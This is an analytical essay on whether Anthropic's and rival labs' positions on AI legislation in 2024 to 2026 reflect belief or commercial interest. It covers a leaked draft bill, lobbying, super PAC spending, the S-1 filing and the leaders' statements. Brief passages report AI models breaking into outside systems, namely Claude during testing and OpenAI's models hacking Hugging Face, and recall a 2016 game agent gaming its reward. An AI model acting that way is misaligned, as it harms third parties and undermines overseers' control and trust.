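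The bill preserves liability, which is more to Anthropic's credit. This fits the company's position in 2024 and its opposition to the Illinois liability shield. A lab that only wanted to protect itself would have had good reason to ask Congress for a shield too.

Cimino wanted courts to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as they can act on urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but to apply a meaningful standard because officials could abuse the power. He accepted that the standard could not be so high that the power was never used. Mowshowitz answered that ordinary workplace hazards are a poor comparison for mistakes that might be impossible to undo. He also noted that under the workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the same sequence for AI, with the government blocking a model first and a court reviewing the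 decision soon afterward.

Mowshowitz's proposal would address much of the risk of abuse while still letting officials act in time. But even a short block can be very expensive for a company, so an official who wanted to punish a lab could do real damage before a judge ruled. Whether the government should have to win in court before blocking a model probably depends on how quickly a dangerous model could cause harm. If stolen weights or an escaped model could cause harm within days, requiring a court win first would often be too slow.

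Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the risk threshold from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider it. The numbers match those in SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to help define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose, whereas Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government could act. SB 53 also doesn't require a risk to be imminent, and it covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well.

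### Distrust of the government

Anthropic had new reasons to fear officials with broad discretion. Early in 2026, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic won a preliminary ruling against the designation on March 26, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*, but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

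The White House then used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Mythos and Fable 5 models, citing cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic withdrew the models from all users to avoid breaking the order by mistake, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* recounts. A company with that experience might well want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power over it. Hashim described the draft as an attempt by a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch" to protect itself.

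But Anthropic was cautious about blocking models before either dispute. The draft's test for blocking a model closely resembles the exception for "imminent" catastrophic risks in Anthropic's July 2024 letter about SB 1047. The events of 2026 may have strengthened Anthropic's view.

The draft also might not have prevented a repeat of the Fable 5 order. Stanciuc reports that it barred other officials from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that it would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. If Cimino was right, the draft would have restricted a new safety power but still let the White House issue the same order again under the existing power that had hurt Anthropic.

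Distrust of the government also doesn't explain the weak rules for evaluators. If the Commerce Department licensed evaluators, it could abuse that power, for instance by approving only those hostile to a disfavored lab. Congress could instead give the job to an independent body or list the required qualifications in the law, but Anthropic's draft proposed neither.

In December, Amodei defended the use of courts on different grounds. He wrote that agencies with unlimited discretion over releases often end up more permissive because nobody forces them to be rigorous, while agencies that must justify their decisions to a court tend to be stricter. He acknowledged that Anthropic had its own biases but asked critics not to dismiss the argument just because it suited the company.

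Amodei's argument has some force, but it doesn't support the draft very well. Commerce would have to justify blocking a model but not leaving it alone, so a cautious or friendly official would find it easiest to do nothing. The argument better supports a system in which an agency must approve each model and defend both its approvals and its refusals in court.

### Self-interest and the search for votes

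The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals. A high bar for blocking models and lenient rules for evaluators would have helped OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as much as Anthropic. The duties on security and containment might have burdened some rivals more than Anthropic, but the critics liked those provisions.

A wish to forestall stricter laws better explains the draft. State laws were becoming more demanding, and the draft would have replaced those on disclosure and outside evaluation with federal rules that only Congress could strengthen. The Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic had publicly praised in August covered the same subjects. In June, Anthropic had demanded a "rigorous" federal law as a condition of preemption, but few safety advocates thought the draft met that standard.

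This is the clearest known case of Anthropic asking for less in private than in public. The commercial-positioning explanation would predict this, but carelessness might also account for it. Amodei and Cimino both admitted that the preemption language was too broad, and a company planning to deceive its supporters would have been reckless to put the evidence in writing and give it to several congressional offices.

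The remaining explanation is that Anthropic weakened the bill to win votes. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not also limit regulation by the states or the federal government. Amodei had concluded from SB 1047 that a bill needed at least one large AI company besides Anthropic to be neutral. He also blamed safety advocates for pushing a bill too strong to become law and for hardening opposition to regulation.

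However, two House members from opposite parties had already agreed on a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic could have endorsed it and asked to add its own provisions on security and containment. The act had not advanced beyond committee, so a majority may not have supported it, but a company seeking the strongest possible law would not normally start by proposing something weaker than an existing bipartisan bill.

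Preemption also drew opposition from both parties. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that Democrats and some Trump supporters similarly resisted his executive order on state AI laws. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed federal efforts to override state law.

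xAI took a more direct route than lobbying. On April 9, it sued Colorado to block the state's AI Act, which mainly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department joined the case against the law two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court then blocked the law completely, according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, and legislators moved to replace it with a narrower one. The suit is consistent with xAI's partial signature of the European code, since the Colorado law had little to do with catastrophes.

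No single explanation fits the whole draft. Distrust of officials explains the role it gives the courts, and concern about catastrophe explains the duties on containment and automated research. The lenient rules for evaluators and the broad preemption are hard to explain except by self-interest or poor drafting.

### The Senate talks

Anthropic's role in the Senate negotiations suggests that at least the blocking provisions were deliberate. In July, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI. Disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to a Punchbowl report summarized in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted to require companies to disclose the risks of their systems publicly, and it objected to giving Commerce an ongoing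 power to obtain injunctions.

The report relied on unnamed sources, who may have wanted to blame Anthropic for the delay. If it was accurate, Anthropic was asking for a stricter law on one point and a milder one on another. Disclosure would have added little burden, because Anthropic already published risk assessments, while an injunction could have taken its main product off the market. A company guided only by its commercial interests would have made the same private requests, but they also matched positions Anthropic had taken publicly since 2024.

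OpenAI supported the Senate talks, while Anthropic was skeptical of them. By September, the senators were discussing a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models, so the talks might have produced more government power than Anthropic's draft would. OpenAI's support was a real change from 2025, when it offered the government a "purely voluntary" partnership. But the senators were also discussing an override of state laws, which OpenAI had wanted all along, and supporting negotiations commits a company to much less than endorsing a bill.

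Some Democrats were preparing alternatives. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Amodei's November proposals

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a much stronger law, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block dangerous training. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. In December he added that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further.

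| Subject | Leaked draft | Amodei's proposals, November–December |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Registered outsiders | Evaluators inside the lab, with access similar to an employee's |
| What the government could block | A model's release or use | Training as well |
| AI helping to build its successor | Provisions on the risks of automated research | A waiting period between models |
| State safety laws | Overrides many of them | Mostly leaves states free to be stricter |

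Blocking training would mean acting long before a model had harmed anyone. Anthropic resisted that kind of enforcement in 2024, when Amodei thought detailed rules were two or three years away. He still preferred a court process to unlimited official discretion, so how much power the government gained would depend on the details.

The proposals also came at a time when they could help repair Anthropic's reputation. But Amodei had called for slower AI development in September, a month before the leak, so criticism of the draft cannot have been the original reason for them. The promise to leave states free to pass stricter laws came later and looks more like a response to the critics.

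Amodei may also have called for a slowdown to protect Anthropic's lead. After the September essay, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argued against letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

A waiting period might not help the leader much, though. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another and each needs six months to build a new generation of models, so the leader is half a generation ahead. If both must wait an extra three months each time, a generation takes nine months and the three-month lead shrinks to a third of a generation. The leader would lose even more if AI-assisted research would otherwise have let it widen its lead. A newcomer trying to raise money might still suffer more from the delay than an established lab with large revenue.

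Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). This is a bigger sacrifice than publishing an essay, but the wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose. Altman and Musk responded favorably to his September plan. His November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

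By December 7, Anthropic had promised to revise the leaked draft but had not published a new version. Amodei was unsure it would write one, and suggested that an informal framework might be more useful to members of Congress drafting their own bills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that he promised to support bills, or seek changes to them, depending on how well they matched his November principles, and that he planned to lobby in person at the state and federal levels. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so he may soon have to take a position on bills that give officials more power than Anthropic's draft did.

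## Political spending and commercial results

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than OpenAI but about a quarter of what Meta spent. It has also given $40 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. Both sums are small for a company that took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic is making a sacrifice. The customers, investors and political allies it has won or lost could matter far more, but it is difficult to tell how many of them it won or lost because of its views on regulation.

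### Federal lobbying

Companies disclose their federal lobbying costs every quarter. These are the totals in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | about 26 | about 13 |
| Google | 13.1 | about 13 | about 6.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | about 3 | 2.22 |
| Anthropic | 0.72 | about 3 | 3.53 |

The 2024 figures come from PowerMap (2026), and those for Meta and Google are the least certain in the table. The 2025 totals are estimates based on quarterly figures in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) and Fortune (2026), and on comparisons with 2026. For 2026, Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives half-year totals for every company but Meta. Meta's total combines a first-quarter figure from Fortune with a second-quarter figure from Issue One, a political reform group. None of these counts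 covers xAI.

Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company.

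In 2024, OpenAI spent more than twice as much on lobbying as Anthropic, but by the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about 60 percent more than OpenAI. This doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic was campaigning harder for safety laws, because the disclosures don't record which side a company took and they cover many other subjects. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and cybersecurity as well as AI safety standards in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). They met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. In the same months, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon and had to withdraw two of its models because of an export control order, so some of the money probably went toward defending its own interests.

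The totals also omit spending by trade groups and lobbying in the states, where Anthropic has taken its clearest positions. Knowing who lobbies for a company reveals little about its positions either, because different companies sometimes hire the same firm. Of the 324 lobbyists Issue One counted working for six technology companies in the second quarter, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, 30 belonged to outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

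More lobbying money goes to opposing AI regulation than to supporting it. Meta alone spent almost four times as much on lobbying as Anthropic in the first half of the year, though on a much wider range of issues. But Anthropic has spent heavily in support of regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

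### Campaign money

Election spending is easier to interpret, because a group that buys advertisements for or against a candidate has to pick a side. Most of this money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them. Some donors are companies, and others are individuals who run or own part of one.

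| Donor | Whose money | Where it went | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company's | Public First Action, which supports AI regulation | $40 million |
| Meta | The company's | Its own super PACs, mainly for state elections | Tens of millions of dollars |
| An OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI | Their own | Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation | A large part of the group's funds |
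| Elon Musk | His own | Republican campaigns | About $474 million |
| Reed Hastings, an Anthropic director, and his wife | Their own | Democrats, over several years | More than $20 million |

Leading the Future's main backers are Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman's donations are good evidence of what he wants from Congress but weaker evidence of OpenAI's position, especially since OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law while Leading the Future was campaigning.

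Meta set up and funded its super PACs itself, so their spending is clearly the company's own. They include the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports state candidates who favor the AI industry, and a separate group for California. Most of the binding American rules on frontier AI have come from state legislatures, so it would make sense for a company trying to prevent more rules to spend money on state politics.

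Musk spent far more than anyone else, but his spending had little to do with AI safety. The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026) describes it as an attempt to keep Congress Republican, so the spending doesn't show whether he still holds the view that led him to support SB 1047. Hastings and his wife gave to Democrats, also for reasons that may have nothing to do with Anthropic.

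Anthropic made its $40 million contribution in two equal parts, the second in late July 2026 (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). The best-known candidate Public First Action backed was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First Action gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting him, as part of a $10 million effort by groups linked to Anthropic. Leading the Future attacked Bores, and he lost to Micah Lasher in June.

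The two networks cared about this race more than any other. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed federal election records and found that Leading the Future and the Public First network spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, to support or oppose Bores (summarized in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). For Leading the Future, defeating the author of a frontier safety law could also discourage other legislators from writing one. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which may be true, though a defeated candidate has reason to say it.

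Both networks were more cautious in the general election. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races. As of October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. It had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke federal disclosure rules. If the watchdog is right, the public records omit information that the group was required to disclose. Earle found that Public First Action had also saved most of its money and had spent only about $100,000 on an advertisement for Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat who favors government oversight of AI.

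Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest general election bet, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, which had an obvious interest in saying so, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same election, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost whatever their views on AI.

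Anthropic's donations fit the belief and regulatory-advantage explanations about equally well, since a company would want sympathetic legislators in either case. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". He was speaking generally, and his point may apply to Anthropic, depending on the law. The donations are harder to explain as marketing, because few businesses would choose an AI supplier for its spending on elections.

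Spending $40 million is a more serious commitment than writing a letter, but it equals about five hours of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company could spend that much on a policy it believed in, or on one with only a modest chance of a financial return.

### Customers

The commercial-positioning explanation works only if customers care about a supplier's safety and treat support for legislation as a sign of it. There is some evidence for the first condition but very little for the second.

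An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety "central to its brand" and warned that a failure could damage the trust of business customers. This is plausible, because companies that let AI agents handle their money or source code have good reason to prefer a careful supplier. But they would care mostly about whether Claude leaked their data or deleted their files, which has little to do with whether Anthropic supported a law on biological weapons.

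Anthropic concentrated on business customers early, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes its lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to that choice. Those customers might have picked Claude because it wrote better code, because Anthropic's sales staff understood their needs, or because Anthropic seemed trustworthy, and sales figures don't distinguish between these reasons.

Results from the third quarter of 2026 give a rough way to separate the commercial effects of Anthropic's politics from those of its products. Revenue grew 45 percent in three months, which was extraordinary by the standards of almost any other company but disappointing by Anthropic's own. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the disappointing growth mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic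 was still backing regulation at the time, supporting the Massachusetts bill and having just made its second donation to Public First Action. If its models caused the slowdown, product quality mattered more to customers than Anthropic's politics did.

But other factors may have affected this comparison. Anthropic disclosed that summer that Claude had broken into outside systems during testing, which could have hurt the company's reputation for safety. Demand may also normally fall in the summer. A better test would offer business buyers the same model at the same price and vary only what they are told about the supplier's safety record and its position on legislation.

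Safety measures can also reduce sales. Many businesses want "zero data retention", meaning an AI supplier keeps no copy of what they send it. But Anthropic wanted to store some of that data to detect misuse of its most capable models, such as cyberattacks using stolen customer accounts. Mowshowitz lists the resulting dispute over Claude Fable among Anthropic's commercial problems that quarter.

*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's response, a system that would store the data in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and, until it was ready, let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention. Anthropic had accepted a safeguard that made sales somewhat harder, but temporarily gave up part of it when important customers objected. That is roughly what one would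 expect from a company that cares about both safety and sales, and it suggests that the two sometimes conflict.

### Recruits and investors

A reputation for safety probably matters more in hiring than in sales, because some AI researchers worry about catastrophe and can choose among several well-paid jobs. The lab employees who signed the letter in favor of SB 1047 are the kind of people it might attract. But Anthropic also offers recruits some of the best models to work on and shares that have risen greatly in value, so its success in hiring does not show how many recruits came for the mission.

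By late 2026, Anthropic was losing support among people who care most about AI safety. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement in which scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a $1 trillion public company that was losing the allies who had helped create it. The signatories mainly objected to what Anthropic was building. Its endorsements of state laws had evidently not been enough to reassure them, so if they were meant to win over the safety movement, they were not working very well.

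Anthropic's support for regulation clearly did not deter investors. Mowshowitz calculates from the company's securities filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But OpenAI and xAI have also raised vast sums while taking quite different positions on regulation, which suggests that investors mainly wanted a share of a fast-growing industry.

### What Anthropic told investors

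On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public. A company can be sued if its S-1 misleads investors about something important, so the contents deserve more weight than a press release. The risk factors section is biased, though, because lawyers fill it with everything that might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits if it does.

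Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, reproduces what Anthropic told investors about regulation. The company said it had advocated rules that could increase its compliance burdens, limit its products, or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors", and that it expected to continue. It also warned that its advocacy might fail and that its positions could bring political backlash.

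The words "relative to competitors" fit poorly with the regulatory-advantage explanation, which assumes that the laws will hurt Anthropic's rivals more. But Anthropic said only that the laws could put it at a disadvantage. Risk factors also describe only what could harm the company, so if Anthropic privately expected a law to hurt OpenAI, its lawyers would have had no duty to mention that there, and good reasons not to.

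Statements about the past are more informative, because a company can't defend them as mere caution. Anthropic wrote that regulators "have" used its safety disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors faced. It also wrote that its advocacy had already attracted criticism from influential politicians. If that is accurate, being open about safety has put Anthropic at a disadvantage that its rivals avoided. This also gives it a selfish reason to want compulsory disclosure, since a law requiring every lab to publish the same information would remove the disadvantage of disclosing it voluntarily.

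The filing also covers Anthropic's newest cause, industry-wide standards on using AI to accelerate AI development. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's business plan depends on that acceleration, the company expects to lose to its rivals without it, and it will not slow down substantially on its own. If so, Anthropic was asking for limits on the activity it considered most important to its future. A company that feared both the danger and falling behind would want such a rule because it would restrain everyone at once. A leading company might also ask for it to protect its position, though a common delay would not necessarily preserve its lead.

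Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in the prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz considers the prospectus's treatment of this brief. This counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic uses fear of AI to impress investors, since the prospectus would have been an obvious place to do so and Anthropic apparently chose to reassure them.

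Shareholders who disliked the company's policy would find it difficult to change. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board. On other matters put to shareholders, an entity belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes. The founders can therefore keep supporting laws that reduce profits. But Mark Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the votes at Meta, which has taken nearly the opposite position, so founder control doesn't show what a company's leaders believe.

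In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) questions whether Anthropic's beliefs and commercial interests are separate. He argues that the company's faith in its commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. If Anthropic's leaders think the world is safer when a careful company is ahead, they may see winning customers and beating OpenAI as safety measures too. They could then sincerely support a law that also helped them win, without noticing a conflict. Thompson's argument is about psychology and would be hard to test, but it is a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's position is insincere because it is profitable.

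### The Pentagon dispute and other political costs

Anthropic's relationship with the Trump administration has been much worse than its rivals'. According to Lansing, Trump called the company an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". In September, he mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Anthropic told investors that it might face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Its filing lists disputes and inquiries involving the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission. But the commission also subpoenaed OpenAI, so that inquiry doesn't clearly single out Anthropic.

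The most serious of these disputes is over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. It arose because the government refused to accept the limits Anthropic sought on military uses such as autonomous weapons, not because Anthropic supported regulation. None of the safety bills would have imposed those limits.

The courts did not connect the designation to safety bills either. The appeals court upheld it in September by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing.

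The Pentagon dispute shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to lose government business over a principle. This is only indirect evidence that they would also accept losses over safety legislation. A company might care a great deal about autonomous weapons and still support SB 53 mainly because it was cheap to comply with.

The June export control order on Mythos and Fable 5 is also hard to connect with Anthropic's lobbying, since the White House gave cybersecurity as its reason. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), thought any company building something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to intervene, and that OpenAI might become more hesitant about its own releases. If he was right, part of what looks like a penalty for Anthropic's politics came from having a very capable model.

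The hostility has had limits. In September, before a summit of AI executives, Trump invited Amodei to a private dinner where they reportedly discussed regulation. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing quickly, so any losses in Washington were small compared with its gains elsewhere. Trump's attacks may even have helped with customers who disliked him, particularly outside the United States.

Anthropic made its second $20 million donation about six weeks after it withdrew its models, and in October it told investors that it would continue its advocacy. A company that backed regulation only for publicity might have become quieter once the government turned on it. But Anthropic had already lost much of the administration's goodwill over military use, so it risked less by continuing to support safety laws than OpenAI would have, which was still on good terms with the White House.

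## What the leaders say they believe

In May 2023, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Despite this shared concern, their companies disagreed about SB 1047 fifteen months later. Anthropic thought the amended bill was probably worth having, OpenAI opposed it, and Google had opposed it unless legislators amended it.

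### Amodei before and after Anthropic had revenue

If Amodei worried about AI before he could profit from saying so, the worry probably did not begin as marketing. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalls a blog post that he and Amodei published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The agent drove in circles instead of finishing the race, hitting the same targets repeatedly while it crashed and caught fire. Amodei loved the boat because "it explains the safety problem," which is that an AI system can achieve the goal its designers set without doing what they wanted.

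Clark told this story in 2025, when it suited Anthropic, but the post dates from more than four years before the company existed, so it is good evidence that Amodei's concern is long-standing. It isn't evidence of what he thought of legislation, and his later requests are a better guide to his views on that subject.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue, as an annual rate | What Anthropic or Amodei publicly supported |
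|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Probably below $1 billion | Published safety protocols, and liability after a catastrophe |
| September–October 2025 | About $7 billion | SB 53's disclosure rules and a federal transparency standard |
| May–August 2026 | $47 billion, rising to $65 billion | Compulsory independent testing, including the Massachusetts proposal |
| November 2026 | About $67 billion | Government power to block dangerous training, and a waiting period between models |

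The 2025 figure comes from *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which put the rate at $1 billion nine months earlier. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the $65 billion. The last figure is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

As Anthropic grew, the cost of meeting some of these requests fell as a share of its revenue. If audits cost $5 million a year, they would take 0.5 percent of $1 billion in revenue but less than 0.01 percent of $67 billion. Growth also increased how much Anthropic could lose from a power to stop a company's models. A one-month block on everything it sold would have cost it about $80 million in sales at the start of 2025 and about $5.6 billion in late 2026.

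Amodei's public requests therefore moved toward the kind of rule that had become more dangerous for his company as it grew. This is some evidence that he believes what he says. But blocking a training run would not affect existing sales at first, so it would cost the company much less than blocking a product. And the bill that Anthropic's staff privately drafted in 2026 would have made it hard for the government to block anything.

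He has not softened his account of the danger either. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", and he doubted that its institutions were mature enough to use it. He also has not exaggerated his past support for regulation. He told KQED in 2025 that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, which is a fair description of his letter to Newsom.

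### Altman from licensing to pacing

Altman once asked for more regulation than any state has since enacted. On May 16, 2023, he proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). He also wanted companies to test their models before release, with outside help, and publish the results (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he called it "essential" to develop regulations that reward safety.

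Two years later, Altman told a different Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". When senators asked about having the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set standards for AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He said he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

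OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly because it thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. That preference can't explain Altman's 2025 testimony, since the senators were asking about federal rules. Altman could reconcile his 2023 and 2025 answers by saying that only much more capable models need a license. In 2023 he did limit licensing to models above some threshold, but he also presented regulation as urgent.

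Both politics and OpenAI's business had changed between the hearings. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was "doing his best to represent his business and fit in with the vibes". In 2023, Altman had told senators that a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and that binding commitments capped its investors' profits. By June 2026, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rozen (2026) pointed out that federal requirements could reduce its profits if they slowed its releases.

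Altman was in Washington that month to argue against mandatory approval again. He asked Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing of AI models, according to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*. Companies did not have to change anything in response to a test, and Rozen reported that Altman wanted to keep it that way. OpenAI had just published a blueprint for federal law that would build on the California, New York and Illinois measures, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. So by then the company accepted federal rules on disclosure and audits but still opposed mandatory government approval.

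In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Altman called the hack the first security incident he had felt very keenly (Сизов, *Сем Альтман прагне уповільнити темпи розвитку штучного інтелекту*, 2026). On July 29, he said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). In 2023, he had criticized an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, saying it lacked technical nuance.

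Altman went further in the fall. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that in September he backed the call and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. He also said that OpenAI now wrote a safety case, a documented argument that an activity is safe enough, before any training run likely to increase capability significantly. The same article quotes him welcoming a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements" but saying that OpenAI need not wait for one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, he and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans.

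Altman may have sincerely changed his mind after OpenAI's models broke into someone else's computers. But the hack also made regulation more likely and gave OpenAI a strong reason to look responsible. The company's later lobbying suggests that this was the motive. Three weeks after Altman endorsed legislation to slow AI down, OpenAI was telling Massachusetts legislators not to require frequent outside testing. His wish for consistent federal rules could explain that, but the Massachusetts proposal was close to passing, while no federal law was.

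Fear of concentrated power might also explain OpenAI's resistance to approval rules. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warned in April that a few people could end up holding power over the future. In July, according to Сизов, Altman suggested that some people who talk about safety want, perhaps subconsciously, to concentrate power. Someone who fears both a catastrophe and a monopoly could reasonably oppose licensing because only a few companies would get licenses. But Altman himself proposed licensing, and it is hard to see how the Massachusetts evaluations would have concentrated power.

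### Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

In July 2026, Hassabis made the most demanding proposal of any Google executive. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted a US-led body to examine frontier models before release and, if necessary, slow the whole industry. His model was FINRA, a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers, is funded by them, and is supervised by a federal regulator. AI companies would fund the new body and technical experts would staff it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). Hassabis treated recent AI-related cybersecurity problems as an early warning of worse biological and nuclear dangers.

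About a month later, Google opposed the Massachusetts proposal, which would have required outside evaluation without letting the state halt a model. The two positions are compatible if Google wanted one national body, run partly by people the industry trusted, and no state rules. But the body Hassabis proposed did not exist, so Google was opposing the only such testing requirement close to becoming law.

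A simpler explanation is that Hassabis does not set Google's lobbying positions. Vipra and Korinek (2023) noted in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also asked for more regulation in 2023 and recommended Europe's data protection law as a template. By 2025 his company was asking the White House to override state laws on frontier models.

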